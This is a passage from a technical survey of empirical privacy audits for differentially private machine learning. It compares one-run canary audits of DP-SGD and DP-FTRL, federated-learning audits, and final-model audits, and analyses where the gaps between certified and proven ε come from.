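Estimating how much an unfamiliar mechanism leaks is harder, because the auditor has no claimed curve to rely on. Comparing accuracy at several levels of abstention provides a partial check. With Gaussian noise and μ = 1, accuracy should rise from 69% on all canaries to 95% on the 1.5% the auditor is most confident about, while with randomised response it should stay the same. But this check can't test the rarest outputs. If a fault left one coin in 10,000 without noise, accuracy would hardly change and the Gaussian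 method would still report an ε of about 4.4, although no finite ε would be correct at δ = 10⁻⁵.

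## One-run audits of DP-SGD with every training step visible

DP-SGD most resembles a simple noise mechanism when the auditor can insert gradient canaries, each with its own coordinate, and see every intermediate model. Training still adds complications, including thousands of steps, random batches and the gradients of ordinary examples. Between 2023 and 2026, the best one-run bound in this setting rose from less than half to more than four-fifths of a proven ε of 8. Most of the improvement came from changes in how auditors convert the canaries' scores into ε, while the attack hardly changed.

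### The first bounds

Steinke and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 Dirac canaries, no two of which shared a coordinate. The audit gave these bounds at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Proven ε | One-run lower bound | Share of the proven value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 44% |

The canaries lowered the model's accuracy at ε = 8 from 78% to 76%. The bounds are somewhat optimistic because each is the best one found after trying several numbers of guesses.

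The share falls as ε rises partly because certifying a large ε with the binomial theorem requires nearly perfect guesses. Even correct guesses on all 5,000 canaries would certify an ε of only about ln(5,000/3), or 7.4. With Gaussian noise, few canaries can be guessed with near certainty.

Steinke and colleagues also varied the training set-up. The audit did not become looser when they added ordinary training examples or when they spread the same privacy guarantee over many steps instead of one. More canaries helped, but with diminishing returns. These results suggest that the main problem was the conversion of guesses into ε rather than the training itself.

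Later methods improved the conversion. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* used Dirac canaries on the same dataset and obtained higher bounds in every setting, with the largest advantage at 1,000 canaries. Its audit was not tight even with 10,000 canaries. Annamalai and colleagues reported its best bound as about 4.5 when the proven ε was 8. This was the highest one-run bound they knew of in 2025. Xiang and colleagues then applied their ranking method to DP-SGD, using 10,000 canaries and guessing on half of them. They obtained higher bounds than both Steinke and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues at every privacy level they tested.

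### From scores to two Gaussians

In June 2026, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the guesses with a model of the scores themselves. Their audit has five steps:

1. The auditor flips a coin for each canary and trains once. At every step, the auditor recovers the noisy gradient sum and projects it onto the canary's direction. For a Dirac canary, this means reading one coordinate.
2. For each canary, the auditor adds up the readings from all T steps and divides by √T. The result is the canary's score.
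3. The auditor separates the scores of absent canaries from those of present ones and treats each group as a sample from a Gaussian. The two Gaussians have four unknown parameters, a mean and a standard deviation each.
4. From the scores, the auditor builds a region that should contain the true values of all four parameters with 95% confidence.
5. The auditor computes ε for the pairs of Gaussians in the region and reports the smallest value.

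For Gaussians P and Q, a closed formula gives the smallest ε that satisfies the definition of differential privacy at the chosen δ, even when their variances differ. When the variances are equal, it reduces to the formula for μ-GDP.

The Gaussian model follows from how DP-SGD works. If a canary is absent, each reading contains only noise with standard deviation σC. If it is present, it joins the batch with probability q and then adds C to the reading. The scores therefore have the distributions

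absent: N(0, σ²C²)

present: approximately N(√T · qC, σ²C² + q(1 − q)C²).

In the main experiment, q = 0.0819, σ = 2.6245, T = 2,500 and C = 1. A present canary joins about 205 of the 2,500 batches, so it adds about 205 to the total before the division by √T. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 131, so the distributions for present and absent canaries are 205/131, or 1.56, standard deviations apart. A single step reveals little, since the canary contributes 1 against noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, but the sum over all steps separates the two groups fairly well.

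The second variance has an extra term because some canaries happen to appear in more batches than others. This term increases the variance by only about 1%.

### How fast the scores become Gaussian

The score of an absent canary is exactly Gaussian under this model. The score of a present canary also contains a count of the batches it joined, which is binomial and becomes Gaussian only as T grows. Agrawal and colleagues measure the error by the largest gap between the true cumulative distribution and the Gaussian one. For C = 1 this gap is

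q(1 − q)|1 − 2q| / (6√(2πT) · [σ² + q(1 − q)]^(3/2)) + O(1/T).

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T in general, and at least as fast as 1/T if q itself shrinks like 1/√T.

With the experiment's parameters, the first term is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly half of δ. An error this large would be a concern at the scores that determine ε. Those scores are about four standard deviations above the mean for present canaries, where the estimated error is only 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, less than 1/400 of δ. The model has no error in the distribution for absent canaries, which is exactly Gaussian. An error there would be more serious, because the definition of DP multiplies that distribution's probabilities by e^ε, which is close to 3,000 here.

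### Results on the same training runs

Agrawal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with an expected batch size of 4,096 and 5,000 canaries. At ε = 8, the model's accuracy was about 70%, and the canaries lowered it by about one percentage point. To compare methods fairly, they applied two earlier audits to the same runs at 95% confidence.

Their method certified an ε of 6.65, compared with 4.70 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.33 for that of Steinke and colleagues. Steinke and colleagues had obtained a similar figure, 3.5, on their own model. The 3.33 may be slightly lower because Agrawal and colleagues corrected for trying several thresholds. Across the privacy levels they tested, the new bounds were 63% to 84% of the proven value.

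The result at ε = 8 meets Modi and colleagues' standard for a nearly tight audit, a lower bound within 30% of the upper bound, but the lower end of the range does not. It is also unclear whether the method beats the one from Xiang and colleagues, which Agrawal and colleagues cite but leave out of the comparison.

The bounds from all three methods changed little beyond about 1,000 canaries. Agrawal and colleagues also report that their method gave a higher bound with 100 canaries than the older methods did with nearly 2,500. This seems too good to be typical. With about 50 scores in each group, a 95% region for four parameters is wide, and a rough calculation gives an average bound of only about 4, which is higher than the older binomial bound but lower than the 4.7 of Mahloujifar and colleagues. A lucky sample could explain the difference, as could a region that is too small when there are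 few scores.

### What accounts for the missing 1.35

The experiment's parameters allow an estimate of where the gap between 8 and 6.65 comes from. Two Gaussians with equal variance and μ = 1.56 have an ε of about 7.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Including the 1% of extra variance raises this to about 7.5, which is the most an auditor could certify from these scores with unlimited canaries.

With 5,000 canaries, each group has about 2,500 scores. The standard error of μ is then about 0.03, and a 95% region for four parameters extends about 3.1 standard errors from the estimate. When ε covers both orders of P and Q, as the definition of DP requires, unequal variances cannot lower it much. The smallest μ in the region is therefore about 1.46, which corresponds to an ε of 6.8.

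| Stage of the calculation | ε |
|---|---|
| Proven guarantee | 8 |
| Scores with their distributions known exactly | about 7.5 |
| Typical bound from 5,000 canaries | about 6.8 |
| Reported bound | 6.65 |

The last difference is within the normal run-to-run variation of about 0.2. Finite-sample caution thus explains roughly 0.7 of the 1.35 gap, or about half. More canaries would shrink this part of the gap, and 20,000 should give a bound of about 7.1.

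Much of this caution is avoidable, because the region must contain all four parameters at once, while the auditor wants only a lower limit on one quantity. If the auditor assumed equal variances and computed a one-sided 95% limit for μ alone, they would certify about 7.1 from the same 5,000 scores.

The calculation also explains why the certified bound can be a smaller fraction of the proven ε when that ε is low. μ shrinks with ε, but its standard error hardly changes. At a proven ε of 1, μ is about 0.27, and accounting for the confidence region lowers it by about 0.09. The certified ε would then be around 0.65, close to the lower end of the reported range.

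More canaries cannot close the gap between the proven value of 8 and the audit's 7.5. If the accounting behind the proven value is tight, the gap comes from information lost in summing the readings, since a sum treats one reading of 10 the same as ten readings of 1. An unusually high reading is strong evidence that the canary joined that batch, so the best score would give it more than proportional weight.

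### Smaller batches

The cost of summing is much greater when batches are small. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the audit with smaller batches and the same proven ε of 8:

| Expected batch size | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 4.52 |
| 2,048 | 3.43 | 4.88 | 6.11 |
| 4,096 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.68 |

They explain the decline by noting that a canary contributes to fewer steps when batches are small, which makes the audit statistically harder. But the main obstacle is the score, a plain sum over all steps, rather than the number of canaries. If training still takes 2,500 steps, a canary joins only about 51 batches of expected size 1,024. The trainer can then keep ε at 8 with much less noise per step, so those 51 steps reveal a lot. The sum mixes them with about 2,450 steps that contain only noise. Even with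 unlimited canaries, this score would support an ε of only about 5. Subtracting about half a unit for sampling error gives 4.5, which matches the reported result.

An auditor of small-batch training would therefore gain more from a better score than from more canaries. This matters because large batches take a lot of compute, and many trainers use sampling rates well below 8%. The headline 84% figure applies to a set-up where a plain sum works well.

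Other settings had little effect. Changing the learning rate from 2 to 16 left the bound between 6.65 and 6.70, and raising the clipping norm from 1 to 10 left it at 6.68. In adaptive clipping, the algorithm adjusts the clipping norm during training and publishes it. The auditor then divides each reading by that step's norm, and the bound was 6.77. These runs are not fully independent checks on the size of the bound. The two older methods gave exactly the same results at learning rates of 2 and 4, which suggests that the runs shared their random draws.

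### Is it the Gaussian model or the missing threshold?

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the improvement to using each score's full value instead of a yes-or-no guess, but a guess loses little information if the auditor knows the shape of the noise. With μ = 1.56, an auditor who guesses whether each canary was included by comparing its score with the midpoint between the two means would be right 78.2% of the time. From 5,000 independent guesses at that accuracy, the auditor could use the formula for Gaussian noise to certify μ ≥ 1.50, or an ε of about 7.0, which is slightly better than the bound from the four-parameter region.

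Most of the gain over the two older methods therefore comes from assuming that the scores are independent and Gaussian. The method of Steinke and colleagues has to allow for randomised response, and the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues has to allow for strong dependence between guesses. Both remain valid where the Gaussian method would fail. Keeping the full scores still helps, because the auditor can estimate the two variances separately without assuming a trade-off curve.

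The noisy-channel audit also used a trade-off curve but reached only about 4.5 on its own runs. Knowing the shape of the noise does not guarantee a tight bound, and batch size and choice of score can matter just as much.

### What the bound assumes

Agrawal and colleagues prove that their lower bound holds with the stated confidence if the scores follow the Gaussian model and the region covers the true parameters. This claim depends on four assumptions, and the evidence for them varies.

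The proof assumes that the gradients of ordinary examples have no component in the canary's direction, which is never exactly true of a real network. A Dirac canary guarantees its own contribution to its coordinate but doesn't prevent other gradients from contributing to it too. Those gradients could shift the readings, and could also add variance because each batch contains different examples.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores from a real training run with those from 500 simulations without background gradients. At every privacy level, the scores of absent canaries matched the predicted Gaussian, apart from small deviations in the extreme tails, where there were few scores. The stability across learning rates is further evidence, since a higher learning rate changes the path of training and therefore the background gradients. If the background gradients did affect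 the scores, they would usually widen both distributions and lower the bound, so they would be more likely to make the audit loose than invalid.

A Dirac canary always contributes the full clipping norm, because the auditor inserts a gradient of length C at every step. The gradient of an ordinary training example can shrink below C as the model learns to classify it, so the formulas for the mean and variance don't carry over to audits with sample canaries.

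**The scores are independent and Gaussian.** Agrawal and colleagues found that histograms of the scores closely match the predicted curves, and that the bound was stable with as few as 50 training steps. They also plotted the scores against the order of the canaries and found no trend. This suggests that the scores all have the same distribution, but it cannot establish that they are independent. The better argument for independence is that DP-SGD adds separate noise to every coordinate and samples every canary separately.

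These tests cannot check the part of the distribution that determines ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that part begins nearly four standard deviations above the mean, so the expected number of canaries there is only about 0.1 out of the 2,500 present. The audit infers the tail from the theory of DP-SGD, which is reasonable for a correct implementation but not for faulty code that leaks only through rare outputs.

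Agrawal and colleagues build an ellipsoidal confidence region by bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed scores to estimate how much the parameters vary. Its coverage approaches the intended 95% only as the number of scores grows. They also describe a simpler region that combines separate intervals for each mean and variance. That region has guaranteed coverage for any number of Gaussian scores, but it gives weaker lower bounds on ε, especially with few canaries.

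They attribute the ellipsoid's advantage to correlations between the estimated means and variances, but those estimates are independent for Gaussian samples. The ellipsoid more plausibly gives higher bounds because it excludes the corners of the simpler region, where all four estimates would have to be badly wrong at once. With 2,500 scores in each group, both regions should be reliable, and the simpler one would still give a bound of about 6.5 by the same rough calculation. The guaranteed region is the safer choice when each group has only 50 scores.

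### Why proven limits on guessing allow this result

Keinan and colleagues proved their limits only for audits that count correct guesses and assume nothing about the noise, so a bound of 6.65 from a Gaussian model does not contradict those limits.

In their simulation at ε = 2, with 1,000 canaries, one per coordinate, the guessing auditor certified 0.49 on average. A Gaussian model of the same scores, with the same kind of four-parameter region, should certify about 1. Both figures are well below 2, mainly because 1,000 canaries are few for such a small μ. Adding canaries can bring the Gaussian auditor closer to 2, but the penalty for δ and the rarity of revealing outputs soon limit the guessing auditor's gains.

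The CIFAR-10 result also partly answers whether interference prevents one-run audits of DP-SGD. When each canary had its own coordinate, 5,000 canaries and a full set of training images produced scores that looked almost exactly like independent Gaussian draws, so interference had no measurable effect in this threat model. For auditors who can insert gradients and see every step, this supports the view of Annamalai and colleagues that the known theoretical limits hardly restrict DP-SGD.

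The audit is still not end-to-end, because the auditor has to alter the training code and record every update.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, phones or other devices compute updates on their own data, and a server combines the updates into a shared model. The server sends the current model to devices in every round, so an attacker could realistically see intermediate models. The privacy guarantee usually covers all of one user's data rather than a single example. Repeating the training hundreds of times for an audit is impractical because each run depends on many people's devices.

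*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeated training by inserting many canary updates that point in random directions. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the auditor measures the cosine similarity between each canary and the model's update, then estimates the mean and variance of these similarities. Steinke and colleagues explain that the audit doesn't need a second run without the canaries because the auditor can compare the same update with a new random direction that wasn't used in training. If the directions come from a suitable distribution, a formula gives the results for absent canaries without an experiment.

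*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2023) designs canaries for the audit. It also needs only one training run, but it audits each round separately, so it provides direct evidence about single rounds rather than the whole run.

Annamalai and colleagues classify both audits as efficient but loose. The two methods used Gaussian approximations or the separate rounds of training before the one-run theorem of Steinke and colleagues became standard. The audit from Andrew and colleagues is the closer precursor to the Gaussian-score method, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. They argue that the methods differ mainly in the statistic. Their model describes the sum of the readings over all of training, while the earlier one describes the angle between a canary and an update.

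### DP-FTRL

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two statistics on DP-FTRL, an alternative to DP-SGD whose privacy does not rely on random batches. DP-FTRL adds noise that is correlated across steps, so much of it cancels in the running total of the gradients. The tree-based version arranges the training steps as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node holds the sum of the gradients below it plus independent noise, and the algorithm builds every running total from a small number of nodes.

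A canary that enters in one round affects only the nodes above its leaf. With T rounds there are L = ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 1 of these nodes, counting the leaf itself. The auditor reads the canary's coordinate at each of them, adds up the readings and divides by √L. If the noise at each node has standard deviation s, the scores have the distributions

absent: N(0, s²)

present: N(√L · C, s²).

Both are exactly Gaussian because no random sampling decides when the canary contributes. Unlike the plain sum in DP-SGD, the sum here is also the best possible score, because all affected nodes carry the same signal and the same amount of noise.

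A more general version of DP-FTRL replaces the tree with a matrix that determines how the algorithm combines gradients before adding noise. The auditor weights each reading by the canary's share in it. The published updates contain correlated noise, but the auditor can invert the last step of the calculation to recover the readings, whose noise is independent.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 in a single pass of 128 rounds, with batches of 380 images and 5,000 Dirac canaries. The matrix version needed 1.75 times less noise than the tree for the same guarantee. They compared their score with one based on the method of Andrew and colleagues, the canary's highest cosine similarity in any round. Their score gave tighter bounds for both versions of DP-FTRL, as expected, because a maximum uses evidence from only one round.

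Because the DP-FTRL score keeps all the information about the canary, sampling error should be the main reason for any remaining gap. At a proven ε of 8, μ is about 1.67, and a 95% confidence region from 5,000 canaries should reduce the certified ε to about 7.4. The same number of canaries should certify an ε of about 6.8 on DP-SGD with large batches, and less with small batches.

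## Stronger adversaries and step-by-step audits

The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers an adversary who sees every update, chooses the canary's gradient at each step and picks the rest of the training data. Few real attackers can do all this. If even this adversary could not reach the bound, better accounting could lower the bound for all adversaries.

### A ladder of adversaries

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) attacked DP-SGD with six adversaries of increasing power, using a classic audit with many runs for each. The table gives lower bounds for five of them at δ = 10⁻⁵. Purchase is a dataset of online customers' shopping records.

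| The adversary chooses | The adversary sees | Dataset | Proven ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random example | Final model | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| A crafted example | All models | Purchase | 2 | 0.25 |
| A new crafted example at each step | All models | Purchase | 2 | 0.37 |
| A gradient at each step | All models | Ordinary | 1 | 0.3 |
| A gradient at each step and the whole dataset | All models | Artificial | 4 | 3.6 |

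The table omits an adversary that crafts an example but sees only the final model. Giving this adversary access to the intermediate models improved its attack only slightly. This may be because it used only their average or maximum error on the canary, which ignores how each update moved the parameters.

The gradient adversary finds the parameters that ordinary training moves least and adds a watermark to them. The watermark is a pattern of alternating positive and negative values with total length C. To detect it, the adversary measures how far those parameters moved in the pattern's direction at every step and computes how likely those movements would be if the watermark were present.

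The last adversary uses the same watermark and also removes the background gradients. It labels random inputs with the untrained network's own predictions, so their gradients are almost zero. It then sets the learning rate to zero so that the noise can't change the network and create new gradients. The proof allows both choices because it holds for every dataset and learning rate. But the model never changes, so it is useless, and the adversary has to read the noisy gradients instead of the models.

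The lower bound of 3.6 is close to the proven ε of 4, so better accounting can hardly lower ε unless it assumes a weaker adversary. Nasr and colleagues point out that theory already implied this for the worst case. The attack mainly confirmed that their method could find the full leakage when it was there.

### How much of the gap was statistical

The last adversary also had the advantage of 1,000,000 runs, compared with 1,000 for the others. The auditors could do this many because a network that never changes needs no real training, while 1,000 repetitions of the weakest attack took 3,000 GPU hours.

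With 1,000 runs on each dataset, a perfect attack can certify an ε of at most 5.60. The practical limit for Gaussian noise is far lower because the auditors used the direct (ε, δ) formula. At a true ε of 2, even the best possible attack would typically certify only about 0.5. The 0.37 certified on Purchase therefore suggests a fairly strong attack, even though it is well below the proven value. The 0.37 may be slightly too high, since the auditors tried four noise levels in each experiment and kept the best result.

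The paper's results section says the artificial dataset tightens the bound significantly, but its conclusion calls the attack using that dataset "only marginally more effective" than one on ordinary data. The experiments do not show which description is right because the dataset and the number of runs changed together.

### Every step as an observation

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, two years later, Nasr and colleagues asked whether a tight audit needs an artificial dataset at all. They kept the ordinary training data, inserted a gradient canary and treated each training step as a separate experiment:

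1. At each step, the trainer draws two batches of ordinary examples and computes a clipped, noisy gradient sum for each.
2. The trainer adds the canary's gradient g, which has length C, to the second sum.
3. The auditor takes the dot product of g with both sums and records one observation without the canary and one with it.
4. The trainer updates the model with the first sum and moves on to the next step.
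5. After training, the auditor chooses a threshold, counts the errors on both sets of observations and converts the error rates into a lower bound on μ for one step.
6. The auditor finds the noise level that corresponds to this μ and uses an accounting program to compute ε for the whole run.

If the ordinary gradients have no component along g, dividing the dot products by C² gives draws from N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it. Each step is then μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ. At a threshold z, the false-positive rate is α = 1 − Φ(z/σ) and the false-negative rate is β = Φ((z − 1)/σ), so

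Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β) = z/σ − (z − 1)/σ = 1/σ.

The threshold cancels out, so with enough observations any threshold gives the right answer. The direct (ε, δ) formula is much more sensitive to the threshold. At σ = 1, its best threshold is so far out in the tail that 5,000 observations gave a lower bound of zero.

Training for 2,500 steps gives 2,500 observations of each kind, whereas a classic audit gets one per run. A Dirac canary gradient did only slightly better than one spread evenly or randomly over all parameters, and moving it to a new coordinate at each step made little difference. If neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement, the auditor can double the signal. *Beyond Membership* (2025) does this by assigning gradients that point in opposite directions to the record and its replacement, so the two gradient sums differ by 2C.

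In most experiments, Nasr and colleagues included the canary in every batch. They had also tried including it in a quarter of the batches, but with 10,000 observations, the error rates did not match the curves from standard accounting, particularly at high false-positive rates, so the choice of threshold would have mattered again. They therefore tested the noise without sampling and used the accounting program to calculate the effect of sampling.

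### Bounds on ordinary data

The main model was a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096. It reached 79% accuracy at ε = 8. The other models were a smaller convolutional network, a three-layer network for Purchase, and a Wide ResNet trained on random pixels and labels. The first number in each table cell is a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence bound, and the second comes from the Bayesian method of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues.

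| Proven ε | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, small network | Purchase | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.40 / 3.73 | 3.34 / 3.80 | 3.54 / 3.60 | 3.14 / 3.52 |
| 8 | 5.80 / 7.09 | 6.12 / 7.12 | 6.40 / 6.94 | 7.14 / 7.12 |
| 16 | 11.14 / 13.95 | 12.08 / 13.80 | 12.42 / 13.80 | 13.14 / 15.14 |

Audits on ordinary images gave bounds close to the proven values, so the artificial dataset of 2021 was not essential. Much of the earlier shortfall on ordinary data came from the statistical method. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the direct (ε, δ) formula with Clopper–Pearson limits gave a lower bound of only 3.63.

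The tightness of the new audit depends on which estimate is used. At ε = 8 on the main model, the Bayesian estimate is 89% of the proven value and the confidence bound is 73%. Nasr and colleagues caution that the two kinds of interval express uncertainty in different ways, and that it is unclear whether the Bayesian approximation gives a sound lower bound. They also acknowledge that their bounds are technically invalid because they chose thresholds on the same observations they used to compute the bounds.

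The 5.80 falls short mostly because of sampling error. These training settings require a σ of about 2.6, so μ is about 0.38 per step. With 2,500 observations of each kind, the Clopper–Pearson limits should lower the estimate of μ to about 0.28, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 5.5 for the whole run.

The result at ε = 1 is harder to explain. If the batch size is still 4,096 and training still takes 2,500 steps, σ must be about 15, so the canary shifts each observation by only about a fifteenth of the noise's standard deviation. Even an auditor making the best use of the Gaussian scores would typically certify an ε of about 0.3, well below the reported 0.75. Smaller batches, more observations or a lucky threshold could account for the difference. The published algorithm allows the auditor to restart training until there are enough observations, but with restarts the audit would need more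 than two runs.

Nasr and colleagues also report that a larger Wide ResNet leaked slightly more than the main one. In this threat model, that is weak evidence that network size affects leakage, because a Dirac gradient has the same length and is obscured by the same noise in both networks. Only background gradients or chance can explain the difference.

### Two runs or thousands

Later papers disagree about how many training runs this method needs. Annamalai and colleagues say it needs two. Agrawal and colleagues say the dot-product audit needs thousands, and they describe it as a test of a single step without sampling.

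An audit with all steps visible needs only two models. For each dataset, Nasr and colleagues trained one without canaries and one with them. The published algorithm does the same with a single model and two noisy sums per step, which also doubles the computation. They averaged the main comparison over ten audits, each with its own pair of models, to show how much the results varied.

The larger number fits another experiment in the same paper, in which the auditor saw only the final model and trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without. The score was the model's confidence in the canary's label rather than a dot product with the updates. Counting observations as runs may also have caused some of the confusion. A classic audit needs a thousand runs to get a thousand observations, while the step-by-step audit gets them in less than half of one 2,500-step run.

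Agrawal and colleagues are right that the measurement covers single steps without sampling. But the reported ε refers to the whole run with sampling, because the accounting program adds the effects of sampling and of combining the steps.

### What the composition theorem supplies

On the main model, 2,500 steps with a μ of 0.38 each would compose to a total μ of 19 if the canary were in every batch. At the real sampling rate of about 8%, the total is about 1.6. The audit never tests the sampling assumption, which reduces μ by a factor of 12. Suppose faulty code used the whole dataset at every step without increasing the noise. The true ε would be above 200, but the auditor would measure the same noise, enter the intended sampling rate into the accounting program and report an ε below 8. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their audit would probably miss a fault in the sampling.

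The audit also pools all the steps, so it can miss faults that depend on how the steps relate to each other. If the code reused each step's noise with the opposite sign at the next step, every observation would still look like an ordinary Gaussian draw, but an attacker could add the two updates and cancel the noise. The audit could also miss a single step without noise, which would change only one of the 2,500 observations with the canary and one of those without it, although it could reveal the canary with near certainty.

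The auditor would also miss an error in the accounting program if the trainer used the same program. The trainer uses it to convert the intended σ into the proven ε, and the auditor uses it to convert the estimated σ into the audited ε, so both values would be wrong in the same direction. Comparing them is in effect comparing two noise levels. Certifying an ε of 5.8 on the main model means showing that σ is at most about 3.4, when the intended value is about 2.6.

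For correct code, the composed value is still a real measure of leakage. The noise is independent at each step, so an attacker who sees all the updates can combine their evidence and approach the composed trade-off curve. The one-run bound of 6.65 from Agrawal and colleagues supports the composed result more directly, because their scores cover the whole run and include the random sampling. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) also uses the dot product at each step, but averages each canary's readings before testing.

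### Does it count as efficient and tight?

Annamalai and colleagues list the method in their introduction among audits that are efficient and tight but heavily modify the implementation, although they later count it as an audit of a single step.

The argument for counting the step-by-step attack as an efficient and tight audit is that it works on ordinary data, needs about two training runs and gives an ε for the full training procedure. The composition theorem is proven, so an auditor does not need to test it. This argument holds if the goal is to check whether the proven ε overstates what the strongest permitted adversary could learn from a correct implementation. The results show that it overstates this little, if at all.

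The opposite answer is better when the auditor wants to verify code. The trainer has to insert a gradient that no example produced, include it in every batch and compute a second noisy sum, so the audited program differs from the one engineers will deploy. The audit also assumes that the sampling is correct and the noise is independent. A close match with the proven ε is good evidence that clipping and noise work as intended in the tested steps, but the rest of the program could still be faulty.

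### Sample canaries with every model visible

An auditor who can insert only training examples has to find one that produces a useful gradient. Few audits have tested this setting, which applies to federated learning when participants cannot submit arbitrary gradients.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues replaced the error-based score of 2021 with the dot product between the canary's clipped gradient and the noisy sum of gradients. They also crafted the canary to stand out from the other examples. The auditor starts with an ordinary example, estimates the average gradient on similar data, and adjusts the example until its gradient is nearly perpendicular to that average. The auditor cannot use the actual batch to estimate the average, because the adversary in the definition of DP never sees gradients without noise. Nasr and colleagues explain in the published version that the canary can change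 during training to suit the current model.

On CIFAR-10, this worked much better than mislabelled, blank or adversarial images. Nasr and colleagues report nearly tight bounds for Wide ResNets at proven ε values below 10, on both real and random data. For the smaller convolutional network, the bounds on CIFAR-10 were far below the proven ε. The two architectures had given similar results with gradient canaries, so the choice of network matters much more when the network determines the canary's gradient. An unsuitable input can make an audit impossible. Modi and colleagues use a blank image as a canary for image classifiers but a random input for a simple network on shopping records, because a blank input sends no signal through that network.

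The nearly tight bounds use observations from only the first 250 of 2,500 steps. Including the later steps lowered the bound on CIFAR-10. An attacker who sees everything could ignore those steps, so the decline must come from pooling strong early observations with weak later ones.

A shrinking canary gradient could explain the decline. If the gradient's length L is below the clipping norm C, μ for that step is L/(σC) instead of 1/σ. The decline did not appear on random data, which is much harder for a network to learn. That fits this explanation, but Nasr and colleagues left the cause to future work.

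The 250 early steps alone cannot support an ε near 8, because with the main model's settings, a full-strength canary would leak an ε of only about 2 over those steps. To reach a bound close to 8, the auditor has to assume that all 2,500 steps leak as much as the first 250, and the CIFAR-10 experiment contradicts this. The result is good evidence about the noise in the code, which is the same at every step, but it probably overstates what an adversary with only sample canaries would learn from the full run.

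Audits of federated learning also point to lower leakage. In *CANIFE*, Maddock and colleagues used crafted examples as canaries and, in realistic settings, measured a per-round ε four to five times lower than the theoretical bound. Stronger canaries might close some of that gap. Hiding the intermediate models makes auditing even harder. In *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024), even strong attacks became much weaker without access to them.

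## Audits that see only the final model

Most trainers publish only the last model, or only let customers query it, although the proof of DP-SGD's ε assumes that every intermediate model is public. Auditors who see every step have come close to the proven bound, so a low result from such an audit suggests that the audit is weak. When the auditor sees only the final model, a low result may instead mean that later training steps obscured what earlier ones revealed.

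Researchers call this the hidden-state setting. According to *The Last Iterate Advantage*, theorists have proved that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy when the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped). Each training step then pulls nearby models closer together, and fresh noise masks what remains of an early difference. The ε of the last model levels off as training continues, while the standard bound keeps growing. These proofs do not cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

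### Choosing the starting point

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the initial parameters so that a single training example, the canary, would stand out in the final model. The privacy proof for DP-SGD allows this because it holds for any starting point. Earlier auditors had started from random values. Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained the network without privacy on separate data of the same kind, so that ordinary examples already had small gradients when private training began. The canary was a blank image, and the score was the final model's error on it.

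Each audit used 200 small convolutional networks, 100 trained with the canary and 100 without. Every training step used the whole dataset. The table gives the average lower bound over five audits, on 30,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Proven ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pre-trained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
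| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

With only 1,000 training records, the bounds at a proven ε of 10 rose to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. The other examples affect the audit because their gradients depend on the noise added so far, and changes in those gradients can blur or counteract the canary's effect. On MNIST, five rounds of pre-training cut the average gradient length at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51, and the bound rose from 3.41 to 6.48. A large clipping norm weakened the audit because the noise grows with the norm but the canary's own gradient does not.

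The low bounds at small ε come mostly from the small number of models. With full batches, a proven ε of 10 corresponds to μ = 2, and an ideal attack would misjudge about 16% of the models. With 100 models on each side, the confidence limits would typically reduce the certified ε to about 6.3. The same calculation gives a certified ε of about 1.5 at a proven ε of 4, and zero at 2 and 1. The MNIST bounds are slightly above these figures, so an audit of this size could hardly have found more leakage.

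These bounds are probably too high because Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the threshold that gave the best bound on the same scores used to compute it, which Dorseuil and colleagues showed inflates results. The bounds also seem too high in a further experiment, where they fine-tuned only the last layer of a large pre-trained network and used 1,000 models per audit. The average bounds were 0.67, 1.62, 3.64 and 9.33 for proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10 (the paper's introduction gives 8.30 instead of 9.33). At three of the four settings, the highest bound from five repeats exceeded the proven ε, including a bound of 1.37 for a proven ε of 1. The paper attributes this to normal variation, but a valid 95% lower bound should be too high in at most one audit in 20.

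### What the final model keeps

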